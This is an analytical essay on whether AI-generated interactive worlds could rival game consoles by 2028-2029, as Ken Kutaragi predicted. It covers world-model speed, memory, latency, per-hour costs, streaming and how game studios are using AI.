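*Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds for a current system on an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card for home PCs. The system generates four frames at a time at a resolution of 864 by 480. Each group of four takes 48 milliseconds with one pass (83 frames per second) and about 70 milliseconds with two (57 frames per second). Running at 60 frames per second allows 66.7 milliseconds per group, so one pass is fast enough and two are slightly too slow. At 30 frames per second, the limit is 133 milliseconds, enough for about four passes if each extra pass adds 22 milliseconds,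 as the second does.

A high frame rate does not guarantee low latency, the delay between a player's input and the visible response. A button press cannot affect a group of frames that is already being generated. Zhang and colleagues measured 112 milliseconds from key press to picture, nearly seven frames at 60 frames per second. That delay may not bother someone looking around a castle, but it could decide a match in a fighting game.

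### Memory beyond the last few seconds

A world model with a short window of recent frames can generate a castle and then a different one when the player turns around. Chen and colleagues define memory as any information that persists from step to step and can still change the output after the frames it came from have left the window. Without memory, they write, an opened door may close by itself and a character may come back with a different face.

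Saving old frames is the simplest remedy, but they take up ever more space, and the system has to find the right one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory*, combined a few recent frames as short-term memory, a map of 3D points for the parts of the scene that don't move, and a small set of older frames to preserve visual detail. Some other systems compress the entire history into a summary of fixed size. This limits the resources needed, but *Memory Forcing* (2025) points out that it also makes it hard to control which details survive. The same paper found that, in Minecraft, models with long-term spatial memory did well when returning to a place but poorly in new areas, while those with only short-term memory had the opposite problem.

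An old frame also shows a place from only one angle. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores small patches of frames. It estimates how far away each patch is and uses the camera's position to place it in three-dimensional space. When the player comes back, the system works out where each patch would appear from the new position. If two patches land on the same spot, it keeps the nearer one, which would hide the other from view. The model uses these patches to guide the new frame and fills any gaps based on the prompt and the surroundings. Characters would leave ghost images behind if stored as scenery, so the system keeps separate reference pictures of them.

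These methods partly work. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu et al., 2026) tested eight world models by having them generate journeys that led away from a scene and back. An AI judge then compared the first view with the view on return. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 did best. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.95 for showing the same scene and 0.82 for getting its layout right when the camera returned to a view it had already shown. When the camera came back from a new angle, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.52, and in some cases a different scene had replaced the original.

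Matrix-Game 3.5 scored only 0.13 for layout from a new angle. Yet when Si and colleagues gave six models a correct history and had them generate only the return, Matrix-Game 3.5 had the best layout results. The patches probably preserve their contents well, but over a full journey those contents include accumulated errors.

All of this concerns scenes in which nothing changes. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested what happens to a burning match or a filling glass when the camera turns away or something blocks the view. All nine models scored handled the change correctly in fewer than one case in ten, and Genie 3 never did. The failures were mostly due to the process being out of view. For two of the strongest video generators, the process moved forward in 85 per cent of cases when it stayed in view and in 17 per cent when it did not. Models with added memory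 did no better and tended even more to freeze the scene, which makes sense if the memory stores old pictures. The models tested date from early 2026 or before. Newer work such as *World Observer* (2026) tries to generate a panoramic video alongside the player's view, so that events can continue out of sight.

A game depends on events that happen off screen. A guard, for example, has to keep walking while the player hides from him, and a game engine updates his position on every pass of its loop, whether or not he is visible.

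### An engine that keeps the state and a model that draws

Matrix-Game 4.0, by Zhang and colleagues, avoids much of the memory problem by bringing back a simple game engine, which tracks health, inventory, collisions and quest progress. The engine also draws a crude version of each frame, with a black sky, a grey checkerboard ground, boxes for buildings and figures made of blocks. A video model turns this sketch into stone walls, thatched houses and smoke. A caption that changes with the game lists the visible objects and what is happening to them. When the player shoots at an oil barrel, the engine determines whether the shot hits, and the model draws the explosion.

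To train the video model, the researchers collected about 1,700 hours of paired recordings from Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. Each pair showed the same play once as blocks and once in full detail. The model therefore learned to translate one kind of picture into another, which is easier than predicting what happens next. An unlocked chest stays unlocked because the engine has a record of it. The model still has to keep the chest's appearance consistent, so it uses stored frames, much as other systems do.

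The hybrid gives up some of the freedom that makes generated worlds attractive. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each game, using scenes of a castle, a desert, a city and a canyon for air combat. They show 40-second sequences that follow the engine's layout, but judge them by eye and give no score. Someone who daydreams about an undersea city would need an engine scene of it and probably new training data.

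Rules are easier to change. A coding agent, an AI that writes programs, turns a player's request into game code. In the researchers' examples, it added a shield that wears out to a shooting game and turned a driving game into a chase where the player must stay close to another car for five seconds. The engine enforces such rules even when the player doesn't want it to, so worlds built this way count against premise 4.

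### What a prompt can and cannot specify

A prompt is a description of what a person wants from the system, usually text and sometimes a picture. In the formula for a world model, it is another condition alongside the past frames and actions. Prompts work well for things that have names. A person can ask for a ruined castle on a cliff at dusk, in watercolour style, and supply a photograph of her brother to make him the gatekeeper. With a coding agent, she can also specify that the gate opens only for someone who answers a riddle.

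Even a clear request leaves most of the result open. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a player who asks for monsters to "swarm in from all directions". In Matrix-Game 4.0, the coding agent decides where the monsters appear, how they move and attack, and what counts as winning. The images require even more detail that the request doesn't specify. A prompt might have a hundred words, while GameNGen generated twenty small frames a second, each represented by 5,120 numbers. The model fills in the missing detail from patterns in its training data. It will tend to produce a typical castle, so the prompt most needs to describe whatever was unusual about the castle the person imagined.

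This is often harmless because the fantasy was already vague there, like the mental picture of the Panthéon. It is a problem when details are definite in her mind but hard to put into words, such as the face of an invented lover or the light in a kitchen she knew as a child. A photograph helps only if one exists. She can also correct the system, since people usually find it easier to see that a face is wrong than to describe the right one. Real-time generation would make each correction quick, which is the best argument that premise 1 supports premise 2, although she would be editing rather than daydreaming if she kept adjusting a face.

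A fantasy also changes as it goes along. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed prompt is not memory, because it does not record what has happened since. If the prompt describes a locked gate and the player opens it, the model may still draw it locked. The changing captions in Matrix-Game 4.0 solve this for events that the engine tracks, but an engine needs a place to store each fact. It can easily store that the gate is open, but storing that the gatekeeper has secretly forgiven the player is harder unless someone has written code for it.

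Premise 2 is therefore true of many fantasies, especially those about places, adventures and characters who already exist in pictures. It is much less true of fantasies whose point is something a picture can't show. In a daydream, a person can simply know that the stranger at the gate is her dead grandfather, even though the stranger looks nothing like him. A system could say so in a caption or have the stranger tell her, but she would still have to imagine that it was true.

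## Whether AI can match a console by 2028 or 2029

If console speed means only frames per second, premise 1 was true before Kutaragi's interview. GameNGen ran at 20 frames per second in 2024, and Matrix-Game 4.0 exceeds 60 on a home PC in its fastest mode. Few people would swap a PlayStation 5 for either, because a console also offers a sharp picture, quick controls, sound, other people to play with and a world that is still there the next day, all for about 20 cents an hour. Generated worlds nearly match consoles on some of these and are far behind on others.

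### Whose prediction it was

Kutaragi did not name a forecaster to 4Gamer, but he spoke for himself in the GameBusiness.jp interview. In 高村's article, "two more years" is followed by *to mite imasu* (と見ています), roughly "the way I see it", which marks the estimate as the speaker's own judgement. But he was talking about the Chinese micro-dramas, and a drama that AI generates while someone watches is easier than a game because the system can prepare the next few seconds in advance. He has therefore predicted live AI-generated video by about autumn 2028, while the harder forecast about console speed may or may not be his own.

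Kutaragi could have heard a similar forecast from the chip industry. In March 2024, a reporter asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, how long it would be before AI generated every pixel of a game in real time. Huang said five to ten years, which means 2029 to 2034, so the two men's ranges overlap only in 2029. Kutaragi spoke two and a half years later, after generated worlds had improved a great deal, so an earlier date was reasonable. His date would deserve more weight than a personal guess if he was relying on a chipmaker's private plans, but nothing in his published remarks suggests that he was.

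Elon Musk set a much closer date, promising in October 2025 that the game studio at his AI company, xAI, would "release a great AI-generated game" before the end of 2026. PC Gamer's *Sony Interactive Entertainment chief says AI will enable 'gaming experiences'* described the game as still unreleased in May 2026. Even a release on time might be poor evidence for Kutaragi's forecast, because an AI could write the code and draw the art in advance, and the finished game could then run on an ordinary engine with no frames generated live.

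Hideaki Nishino, who runs Sony's games division, said in a corporate strategy presentation that AI would enable "gaming experiences like never before", but he gave no year in the remarks PC Gamer quotes.

### Progress since 2024

In late 2024, AI-generated worlds could not stay consistent for long. Willison noted in *Genie 2* that Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft by the startups Decart and Etched, lost the player's location and generated a new world whenever the player looked straight up or down. Genie 2, which Google DeepMind announced that December, could turn any image into a scene to explore. Its picture had only 360 rows of pixels. It could run for 60 seconds at most and often went wrong much sooner, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated*. The full version also needed a few moments to produce each response. Google DeepMind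 (2024) presented it as a way to train AI agents in endless new worlds and to try out ideas for interactive experiences, so it was not really competing with consoles.

Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and ran in real time. According to the abstract of *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at the NeurIPS AI conference, it ran at 720p and a steady 24 frames per second, with worlds that stayed consistent for minutes. Users could also add rain or a new character by typing a request. In January 2026, Google opened the system to American subscribers to its most expensive AI plan through an experimental prototype, which limited each session to 60 seconds (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

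Genie 4 appeared on 27 October 2026, three weeks after 4Gamer published Kutaragi's forecast. It is Google's first real-time world model that generates sound, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026), and only selected testers can use it. Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's description of Genie 4's worlds as the "most photorealistic and interactive" yet.

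The table compares a current console with published figures for generated worlds. Unlike Genie 3, Matrix-Game 4.0 relies partly on a simple game engine.

| | PlayStation 5 | Generated worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Largest picture | 3840 × 2160 pixels in most games | 1280 × 720 (Genie 3); 864 × 480 (Matrix-Game 4.0) |
| Frames per second | Usually 30 or 60, up to 120 | 24 (Genie 3); 57 to 83 (Matrix-Game 4.0) |
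| Delay after a button press | Roughly 50 to 150 ms | 112 ms (Matrix-Game 4.0) |
| How long the world lasts | As long as the saved file | Minutes (Genie 3) |
| Players in one world | 100 in Fortnite | Two, in a research demonstration |
| Sound | Yes | Yes (Genie 4) |
| Cost per hour of play | About 19 cents | Roughly $1 to $4 |

### Picture, speed and sound

A model can trade resolution for frame rate, so it makes sense to multiply the two and compare pixels per second. Genie 3 generates 1280 × 720 pixels at 24 frames per second, or about 22 million pixels per second. A console game at the highest resolution in the table and 60 frames per second shows about 498 million, which is 22.5 times as many. To close that gap, the number of pixels generated per second would have to grow about 2.5-fold each year from August 2025 to the end of 2028, or about double each year if the deadline is the end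 of 2029.

They had previously improved much faster than that. GameNGen generated about 1.5 million pixels per second in August 2024, and Genie 3 generated about 14 times as many a year later, although it probably ran on more powerful hardware.

The gap is also smaller than it looks from these figures. Many demanding console games draw a smaller picture and enlarge it to fill a 4K television, and a generated world can do the same. At 1920 by 1080 pixels and 60 frames per second, it would need only 5.6 times as many pixels per second as Genie 3 produces. Matrix-Game 4.0 already generates 34 million pixels per second on one graphics card in its fastest mode.

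Controls have not improved as evenly. LingBot-World, a model that the Chinese company Ant Group released for public download in January 2026, produced 16 frames per second, but its developers promised only a delay of under a second. A delay close to a second would ruin most action games. Matrix-Game 4.0's delay of 112 milliseconds is within the range of ordinary console games, which varies with the frame rate, the game and the television.

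Kutaragi's forecast covered music as well as video, and music is the easier of the two. In June 2025, Google released Magenta RealTime, a free model that generates music in two-second pieces. Each piece took about 1.25 seconds to generate on hardware that Google offered for free, so the music could play continuously. A change of style takes a couple of seconds to be heard. Players may not mind that delay in a soundtrack, but the clang of a sword has to come when it hits the shield. Genie 4 generates sound and picture in one system, which should make that timing easier.

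### A world that lasts and that other people can enter

A saved file of a few megabytes can restore a console game's world exactly after ten years. Generated worlds have nothing comparable, though they have improved. Genie 2 could remember places for around 10 seconds after they left view, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025). Google DeepMind put the figure for Genie 3 at about a minute. If memory kept growing sixfold every eight months, it would reach ten hours around the end of 2027.

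However, that calculation uses only two data points, and the type of memory matters as much as its length. A longer record of old frames would help Genie 3 redraw a place from a new angle, but not calculate how far a match has burned while out of view.

Google seems to be giving some of this work to other models. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* credits Gemini models with "complex reasoning" that helps keep a simulation coherent. If that means a language model keeps a written record of the world, that would be sensible, because a fact like "the chest is unlocked" takes only four words to store and doesn't degrade over time.

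AI is further behind on worlds that several players share. In an ordinary online game, a server holds one game state and each player's machine draws its own view of it. If one player burns down a bridge, the others can't cross it. A world model that generates each player's pictures separately has no shared state, so a bridge that one player burned down may still be standing in another player's view.

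In May 2025 the Israeli startup Enigma Labs demonstrated one solution with Multiverse, a two-player racing game. It stacked both players' frames and had the model predict them as a single picture, so that a car overtaking in one view also overtook in the other. Each additional player adds to the picture the model must generate, and with standard attention the computation grows faster than the picture does. Extending the method to a hundred players would therefore require an extremely large amount of computation. When Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, it listed interactions between several independent characters in a shared world among its unsolved problems.

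The hybrid design of Matrix-Game 4.0 would make both goals easier to reach. Its engine already keeps a game state. A server could save and share that state in the usual way, and each player's model would draw the scene from it. Two players might see different carvings on the same gate, but they would agree on whether it was open.

By the end of 2029, some system will very likely (perhaps a 90% chance) generate pictures and sound that match a 2026 console in sharpness and frame rate. A hybrid of AI and a game engine that also keeps a world intact for weeks and supports several players is likely too. The chance of a world model doing all of this without an engine looks closer to even. Whether Kutaragi was right may then depend on whether output that relies on a console-like engine still counts as AI generation, which his wording doesn't exclude.

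He also used "today's" consoles as the standard. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that Sony was considering launching the next PlayStation in 2028 or 2029, so players who try a generated world in 2029 may compare it with that machine instead.

### Kutaragi's case against consoles

According to GamesRadar+, Kutaragi told Dring he had doubts about the future of such machines, starting with the price of hardware, particularly graphics boards. The "lightweight platform" he imagines instead would presumably need only a screen, controls, and enough computing power to play video streamed from a server.

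The history of console prices supports his complaint. Consoles used to get cheaper as chipmakers learned to fit the same circuits onto less silicon. The PlayStation 2 cost $299 in the United States in 2000 and $99 by 2009. The PlayStation 5 with a disc drive started at $499 in 2020 and cost $550 by August 2025. In 2026, a speaker at CEDEC, Japan's main conference for game developers, argued that slower chip progress is one of several barriers to any new generation of consoles (葛西, *今この時代に「次世代ゲーム機」は可能なのか？*, Game*Spark, 2026).

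A shortage of memory chips has pushed prices up further, and GamesRadar+ attributes much of the shortage to AI. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and advance orders for AI now take up about half of available memory capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026). AI is therefore contributing to the high prices that Kutaragi says it could free people from.

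His remedy needs memory too. A PlayStation 5 has 16 gigabytes, and the Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip for AI, has 80. A console whose owner plays for 10 hours a week sits unused for the other 158. In theory, sixteen such people could take turns on one H100, using 5 gigabytes each. But the H100 uses a faster kind of memory that takes roughly three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as the ordinary kind, so those 5 gigabytes are equivalent to about 15. Moving play to servers would therefore save almost no factory capacity, even with perfect turn-taking. Since most people want to play in the evening, it would probably make the shortage worse until one chip can serve several players at once.

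Sony's engineers evidently expect the company to sell more hardware. In October 2025, Mark Cerny, the lead architect of the PlayStation 5, presented chip designs that Sony was developing with AMD, partly to run AI models faster. He said he hoped to use them in a console in a few years. If a world model can run on such a chip, Kutaragi could be wrong about consoles even if he is right about AI generation.

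### What an hour costs

Someone who plays a $600 console for 10 hours a week over six years gets 3,120 hours of use, at about 19 cents an hour. A $650 console would cost 21 cents an hour. Electricity adds roughly 3 cents an hour in the United States, and games cost extra.

On a server, the basic formula is

cost per player-hour = rent of the chip per hour ÷ players it serves at once

An H100 has typically rented for about $2 to $4 an hour. The table leaves out the network, the staff and the provider's profit.

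| Players per chip | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| 16 | $0.13 | $0.19 | $0.25 |

At $3, a chip would have to serve about 16 people at the same time to match the console. In January 2026, each user of Google's Project Genie had a chip to themselves for the whole session, according to Shlomi Fruchter, one of the leaders of the Genie 3 project. He told TechCrunch that Google had set the 60-second limit so that more people could have a turn. The startup Odyssey, which streams interactive video from H100s, put its costs at $1 to $2 per user-hour in May 2025.

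Sharing a chip among users is harder with a world model than with a chatbot. A chip running a chatbot spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and it can then use them to answer many people in little more time than it takes to answer one. A world model has to process thousands of image patches for every frame, so a single player can use most of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Serving more players per chip will depend mostly on faster chips, smaller models and fewer passes through the model.

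Matrix-Game 4.0's fastest mode could serve two players at 30 frames per second, with a little to spare. Serving sixteen players at 60 frames per second and 1920 by 1080 pixels would require about 2 billion pixels per second, 58 times that mode's output. To reach that by the end of 2029, speed would have to increase nearly fourfold every year, assuming that the work grows in proportion to the pixels and that the server's chip is about as fast as the RTX 5090 graphics card in Zhang and colleagues' test. The newest data-centre chips are considerably faster, but they also cost more to rent. Progress at that pace is possible, given the 14-fold gain between GameNGen and Genie 3, but this requirement is much harder to meet than the one for the picture alone. A service as cheap as a console by 2029 is probably somewhat less likely than not.

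A generated world could also run at home. The RTX 5090 graphics card cost $2,000 at its launch in January 2025, before the memory shortage became severe. Over the same 3,120 hours, that comes to 64 cents an hour, not counting the rest of the computer. This is cheaper than renting a chip without sharing it, but the buyer has to pay the $2,000 up front.

The console costs more per hour for people who play very little. Someone who plays for one hour a week gets 312 hours from it in six years, at $1.92 an hour. If a rented chip costs $3 an hour, the console is cheaper only for people who play more than 200 hours in all, or about 38 minutes a week. Occasional players could therefore be the first to find a generated world on a server good value, particularly if their phone or television can show it.

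Ordinary games already run on servers at prices close to a console's. In early 2026, the top plan for Nvidia's GeForce Now, which streams games from data centres, cost $19.99 a month in the United States for up to 100 hours. That is 20 cents an hour for a subscriber who used every hour, and about 46 cents for one who played 10 hours a week. Kutaragi's complaint about expensive machines is therefore an argument for streaming of any kind, and it will be hard for AI-generated worlds to beat ordinary streamed games on price.

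### The delay a network adds

A picture from a server always arrives later than one from a console in the player's home. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds to the round trip. The actual delay is longer because the signal passes through many switches, the server has to compress the video, and the player's device has to decompress it. Nvidia asks GeForce Now customers for a network delay below 80 milliseconds and recommends less than 40.

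If Matrix-Game 4.0 ran on a server with a 40-millisecond network delay, a button press would take about 152 milliseconds to show on the screen, or nine frames at 60 frames per second. Faster generation should reduce the model's share of this delay, but companies can reduce the network's share only by building data centres closer to players, which makes it harder to keep every chip busy.

Google has already tried to replace the console with streaming. Its service Stadia opened in November 2019 and shut down in January 2023. Google said it had attracted fewer users than expected. Stadia was quick enough for many games, but most of them were also available on machines people already owned. A generated world that no home machine could run would at least give people a reason to put up with the network delay.

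The work could also be split between a server and a device at home. The server could keep the game state and invent new places and characters, which doesn't have to happen within a sixtieth of a second, while a modest chip at home generated images of the player's immediate surroundings. Network delay would then matter much less, and the home device could be lighter than a console, though it would still need enough memory and a chip that can generate 60 frames per second.

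## Whether AI replaces games or helps to make them

In his GameBusiness.jp interview, Kutaragi described a future in which people still make games, and AI lets teams of 10 or 20 make the kind of big-budget game that now takes hundreds or thousands of people. This differs from the future in the headline.

### Whether both predictions can come true

AI can help studios build games, and it can also generate a world while someone plays, so both predictions could come true. But if AI made games easier to build, it would also make them harder to replace. If 20 people could make a big-budget game, studios would probably release many more of them at lower prices, and AI-generated fantasies would have to compete with all of them.

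The two futures also become more alike as teams shrink. If a team can shrink from 1,000 people to 20, it may eventually shrink to one, and that person could be a player who wants a game for the evening. Matrix-Game 4.0's coding agent already writes new rules when a player asks for them. Someone who requested a whole game this way would be both living out a fantasy and playing a game. Kutaragi's predictions are therefore compatible if games become part of a wider medium, but they conflict if authored games die out, because his teams of 20 would have no customers.

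Kutaragi's other remarks suggest he expects people to stay involved. 高村 reports that he compares current AI to a newborn baby and wants people to teach and drill it instead of accepting its output as is. He calls people who can do this "superhumans".

He also told the panel about seeing a short film by John Lasseter, who later directed *Toy Story*, at the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH. According to 高村, Kutaragi concluded from it that technology alone does not make entertainment, and that artists, designers and writers are also needed. That is an odd belief for someone who expects customers to daydream their own content, unless he thinks the customer or the AI can do the artists' part, and he has not said which.

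Kazuma Kaneko, the artist best known for designing the characters of the Megami Tensei role-playing games, has tried raising an AI in roughly this way. In April 2026 his employer, Colopl, released *Kazuma Kaneko's Tsukuyomi*, a card game with 3,600 cards generated by an AI model that reportedly learned from his art. Automaton's *Megami Tensei artist Kazuma Kaneko thinks AI replacing parts of game dev* (2026) describes boycotts among his fans, particularly outside Japan. In an earlier interview with the same site, Kaneko said that teaching the AI to draw like him took longer than making the art from scratch. The AI saved him no time if he meant the whole set of cards, but if he meant only the first few, it may have saved time later. That would make AI most useful to a small team that needs many similar things.

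### What the AI dramas show

Kutaragi's main example of the new way of working is the AI-made short drama from Zhejiang, which its producers revise to suit viewers. He told 高村 that it is the latest stage in a sequence from cinema films to television seasons to Netflix, which releases a whole series at once.

Revising a drama in this way differs from turning a person's own fantasy into content, because viewers signal only that they want more, and the producers respond to thousands of these signals together. A person with an unusual fantasy would have no more influence over such a drama than over a television series. Makers of online games have done something similar for years, changing the levels that players abandon.

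Games are also harder to revise than dramas. If a producer replaces the third episode of a drama, the first two still work. In a game, a change to how swords hit can make a later enemy impossible to beat, and a change to how the player restarts can corrupt saved files. A person or program has to play the whole game again after each change. The dramas show that AI can make trial and error cheap for stories people watch, but they are weak evidence about big-budget games.

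### How small a team can get

Suppose a big-budget game takes 500 people five years, or 2,500 person-years of work. For 20 people to make it in three years, or 60 person-years, AI would have to make them about 42 times as productive. That is within the range Kutaragi gave when he said AI could do the work of ten or even a hundred people.

The difficulty is that some work will probably stay at human speed, such as deciding whether a fight is fun. If people still do a share s of the work unaided and AI makes the rest 100 times faster, the overall gain is

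1 / (s + (1 − s)/100)

The table applies this to the 2,500 person-years.

| Share of the work people do unaided | Overall gain | People needed for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 91 |
| 5% | 17 times | 50 |
| 2% | 34 times | 25 |
| 1% | 50 times | 17 |

A team of 20 could therefore do only 1 to 2 per cent of the original work itself. That estimate is a little low, because a small team also needs fewer managers and meetings, the advantage Kutaragi cares about most. But the standard for big-budget games changes over time. A studio with 500 people can use the same AI, and players may come to expect whatever that studio produces. A team of 20 may one day match the big-budget games of 2026 but still fall short of those being made by then.

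Small teams were catching up with large studios before generative AI could help them much. The best-known example is *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game that reviewers praised as highly as any big production of 2025. A French studio made it in roughly five years with a core team of about 30, plus outside contractors, and used Unreal Engine for much of the work that once required a large graphics team. AI contributed very little to the game, but the studio had used some AI-generated textures as placeholders, and the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes when this came out.

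Independent studios have the most to gain from an AI assistant, but many don't want one. GamesRadar+'s *It creates lesser games* is about 25 independent developers who avoid generative AI. Because a reporter selected them, they can't show how common this attitude is, but their refusal does show that low cost doesn't persuade everyone. Some of those who refuse may be the people most likely to make an unusual game with a team of ten.

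### AI agents that write whole games

Researchers have also tested how well AI makes games without a team. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Code to Playable Systems*, gave AI agents design documents for 50 small games, ten on each of five game engines, including Unity and Unreal. The agents had an hour per game. A program then played the games with real inputs and checked, for example, whether a player could finish the game, quit and find the saved world intact.

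Across strong and weak models, only 16 per cent of the runs produced a game that the program could play to the end. The agents earned most of the points for a project that builds and loads, but usually less than half of those for gameplay. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best model on several engines, averaged 77.6 points out of 100 on Unity and 54.8 on Godot, a free engine.

Engineers working with coding agents did far better on the same documents, averaging 96.4 points after 6 to 14 engineer-hours per game. The comparison is not quite fair, since the engineers had more time and Dong and colleagues released a task only if its human-directed version scored at least 90. But the agents working alone mostly failed to notice that their games were unfinished, and lack of time was probably not their main problem. They handed in nine games out of ten before the hour was up, and the runs that used more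 computation did not score better.

That weakness may not last long. The researchers wrote instructions that made agents list the requirements, play their own game, and replay the affected parts after every repair. On difficult games, this raised the scores of three models by 14 to 24 points out of 90, which made up a good part of the difference without a new model.

These results are the best support for Kutaragi's picture of AI as a partner, because one engineer with a coding agent could finish a small game in a day or two. But the games average fewer than three scenes and about 14 kinds of character or object, and a player can finish a typical one in about 39 steps. Nobody has shown that an engineer could work as quickly on a game thousands of times larger, where the parts affect each other in far more ways.

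Agents do worse when nobody writes the design document for them. In *GameRecreationBench*, Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had seven AI systems play 100 existing games and rebuild them without seeing the code. The best system, which again used GPT-6 Astra, scored 55.12 out of 100. It earned 69.9 per cent of the points for the opening of a game but only 45.7 per cent for what came later. The leading systems rebuilt about 90 per cent of the gameplay they encountered, but that was at most a quarter of the total because they seldom reached the later levels and modes.

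An AI judge scored these rebuilt games from video recordings, so the exact figures are uncertain. *SWE-Game* (2026) used human labels to test ways of checking 100 agent-built games. Giving equal weight to working and broken features, a judge watching video was right about 78 per cent of the time, and checks that ran inside the game were right about 93 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues tried a second judge on a sample, and it gave scores about six points higher but ranked the seven systems in the same order.

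In *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), an earlier test of 140 game-making tasks, agents were consistently better at mechanics than at content and presentation. They could make a character jump and a door open, but struggled to turn this into a full game that looked finished. That weakness matters more for fantasies, because someone who wants to step into one probably cares more about how the place looks than about the jumping.

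None of these tests measures whether a game is good. Someone else had already decided what was worth making, and the agents had a document to follow or an original to copy. A perfect score would mean that they had done so faithfully.

### What designers told Microsoft they needed

Microsoft researchers led by Katja Hofmann looked at that earlier stage of deciding what to make. They interviewed 27 people from creative teams at game studios before designing WHAM, the World and Human Action Model, which they presented in Nature in 2025. According to the journal's press release, the developers mainly complained that existing AI tools offered too few different ideas and did not suit a design process in which developers need to keep adjusting each part of a game.

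The team trained WHAM on seven years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, a 3D game in which two teams fight each other. WHAM learned to continue a scene in several ways that obeyed the game's rules, and designers could adjust the results through a visual interface and try again. Hofmann and her colleagues concluded that a tool like this was unlikely to be the end point of a design process and should assist human designers.

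The WHAM researchers chose the problem well, but the training data limits their solution. WHAM can suggest new situations for a game that people have already played for seven years, but designers most need ideas before a game exists. The researchers expect the method to transfer easily to other games, though each of those would also need recordings of play.

Kutaragi's real-time generation might help designers sooner than it helps players. A designer can tolerate a castle that changes when she looks away, because she only wants to know whether the idea is worth building. If it is, a team can build it in an ordinary engine. The interviews took place before the coding agents of 2026 existed, so developers might make different complaints today, but they needed to adjust games repeatedly long before they had AI tools.

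### Authored games with AI inside

Some games already combine fixed rules with content that AI generates during play. In *AIドット絵バトル* ("AI Pixel Art Battle"), released on 21 August 2026, players draw a monster that looks as if it could beat their opponent's. An AI then gives it a name and abilities and decides how well it fares against the other monster. *「相手に勝てそう」なドット絵モンスターを描いて戦う対戦ゲーム『AIドット絵バトル』8月21日17時より配信開始* (はくまいさん, 2026) also describes modes for drawing to a theme and for fighting in teams.

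This is close to what Kutaragi described to 4Gamer. A player imagines something, the AI makes it work, and her fantasy is the content. But the developers decided that monsters fight and that one of them wins, so the result is still a game.

*妹に運転を教える* ("Teaching My Sister to Drive") gives the AI a bigger role. The AI sister has a licence but almost never drives, and the player has to guide her through a series of courses by voice. はくまいさん (2026) reports in *「AI妹」に声で運転方法を伝えるゲーム『妹に運転を教える』2027年1月19日に発売決定* that the game will go on sale on 19 January 2027 and have a multiplayer mode.

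The free demo drew attention partly because its AI bill passed $1,000 a day. At that rate, a year would cost $365,000, more than many small teams spend on making a game. An extra hour of play costs the makers of an ordinary single-player game almost nothing, but a live AI character costs them money whenever someone talks to it. AI can make a game cheaper to produce but more expensive to run, and a team of ten may find the running costs harder to cover than a large publisher would.

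### Where developers draw the line

Large companies mostly present AI as a tool for routine work. Capcom, which makes Resident Evil and Monster Hunter, uses AI agents to look for bugs overnight. One agent reports possible faults and another compares them with the director's concept for the game, so people have much less to check in the morning. Shinichi Inoue, the vice president in charge of this work, says AI surpasses most people in intelligence. In Video Games Chronicle's *Capcom*, he says it still falls short of the company's creators in "sensibility", so it makes sense for people to concentrate on that.

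Inoue's aim is very similar to Kutaragi's. He wants to return to a time when everyone on a team could talk over an idea, agree on it and carry it out. But the line between routine work and art is less clear than Capcom suggests, because an agent that judges whether something fits the director's concept is making a small decision about taste. Inoue was also speaking at a Google Cloud event, about a month after players learned from a Google employee that Capcom was using AI, so he had good reason to sound reassuring.

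Sony's games chief, Hideaki Nishino, went further and promised that the vision, design and emotional impact of Sony's games would "always" come from its studios and performers. Mockingbird, one of Sony's AI tools, uses recordings of actors' faces to animate 3D models in a fraction of a second, work that used to take hours. Nishino expects cheaper production to bring more creators into the market and give players more variety. PC Gamer replied that not all the artists who used to animate faces and hair will become directors of new games, and that some will lose their jobs. Both could be right, since the number of games can rise while the number of people working on each one falls. Nishino gave no reason for "always", and Sony needs actors and artists to keep working with it, so it would say the same whatever it expected.

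Masahiro Sakurai, who created Kirby and directs the Super Smash Bros. series, is more openly torn. He said at an event in November 2026 that he does not use generative AI, even to try out ideas, and that *Kirby Air Riders* contains none. He thinks that people do not yet trust AI images, that using AI must not mean exploiting anyone, and that for now his team gets better results by thinking for itself. But he also finds game development far too hard, according to the games magazine Famitsu, with some games losing money despite selling millions of copies. He thinks developers who simply refuse AI may fall further and further behind. His worry about exploitation would remain even if AI improved enough to remove his doubts about quality.

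Kaneko calls it "inevitable" that AI will replace some jobs. He compares it to the sewing machine, which put many seamstresses out of work while the finest hand sewing survived in haute couture. He thinks the game creators who survive will be those who can control an audience's emotions. He argues that AI cannot do this because it lacks the "impure" and selfish desires that lead people to surprise or disturb one another. His comparison suggests that AI may do more than assist, since haute couture employs very few people and nearly everybody wears clothes sewn by machine.

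*コジマプロダクション設立10周年* (もぐ水, 2026) quotes Hideo Kojima, the director of Metal Gear Solid and Death Stranding, as saying that the process of making something is the real creation. This is a good reason for Kojima to go on making games, but a player who never sees the process needs another reason to prefer the result. One may be that people who build a thing slowly keep discovering what it should be, much as Microsoft's 27 developers described. Kojima is closer to Kutaragi on the future of the medium, and told the same interviewer that games, films, manga, music and fashion have become one in the digital world.

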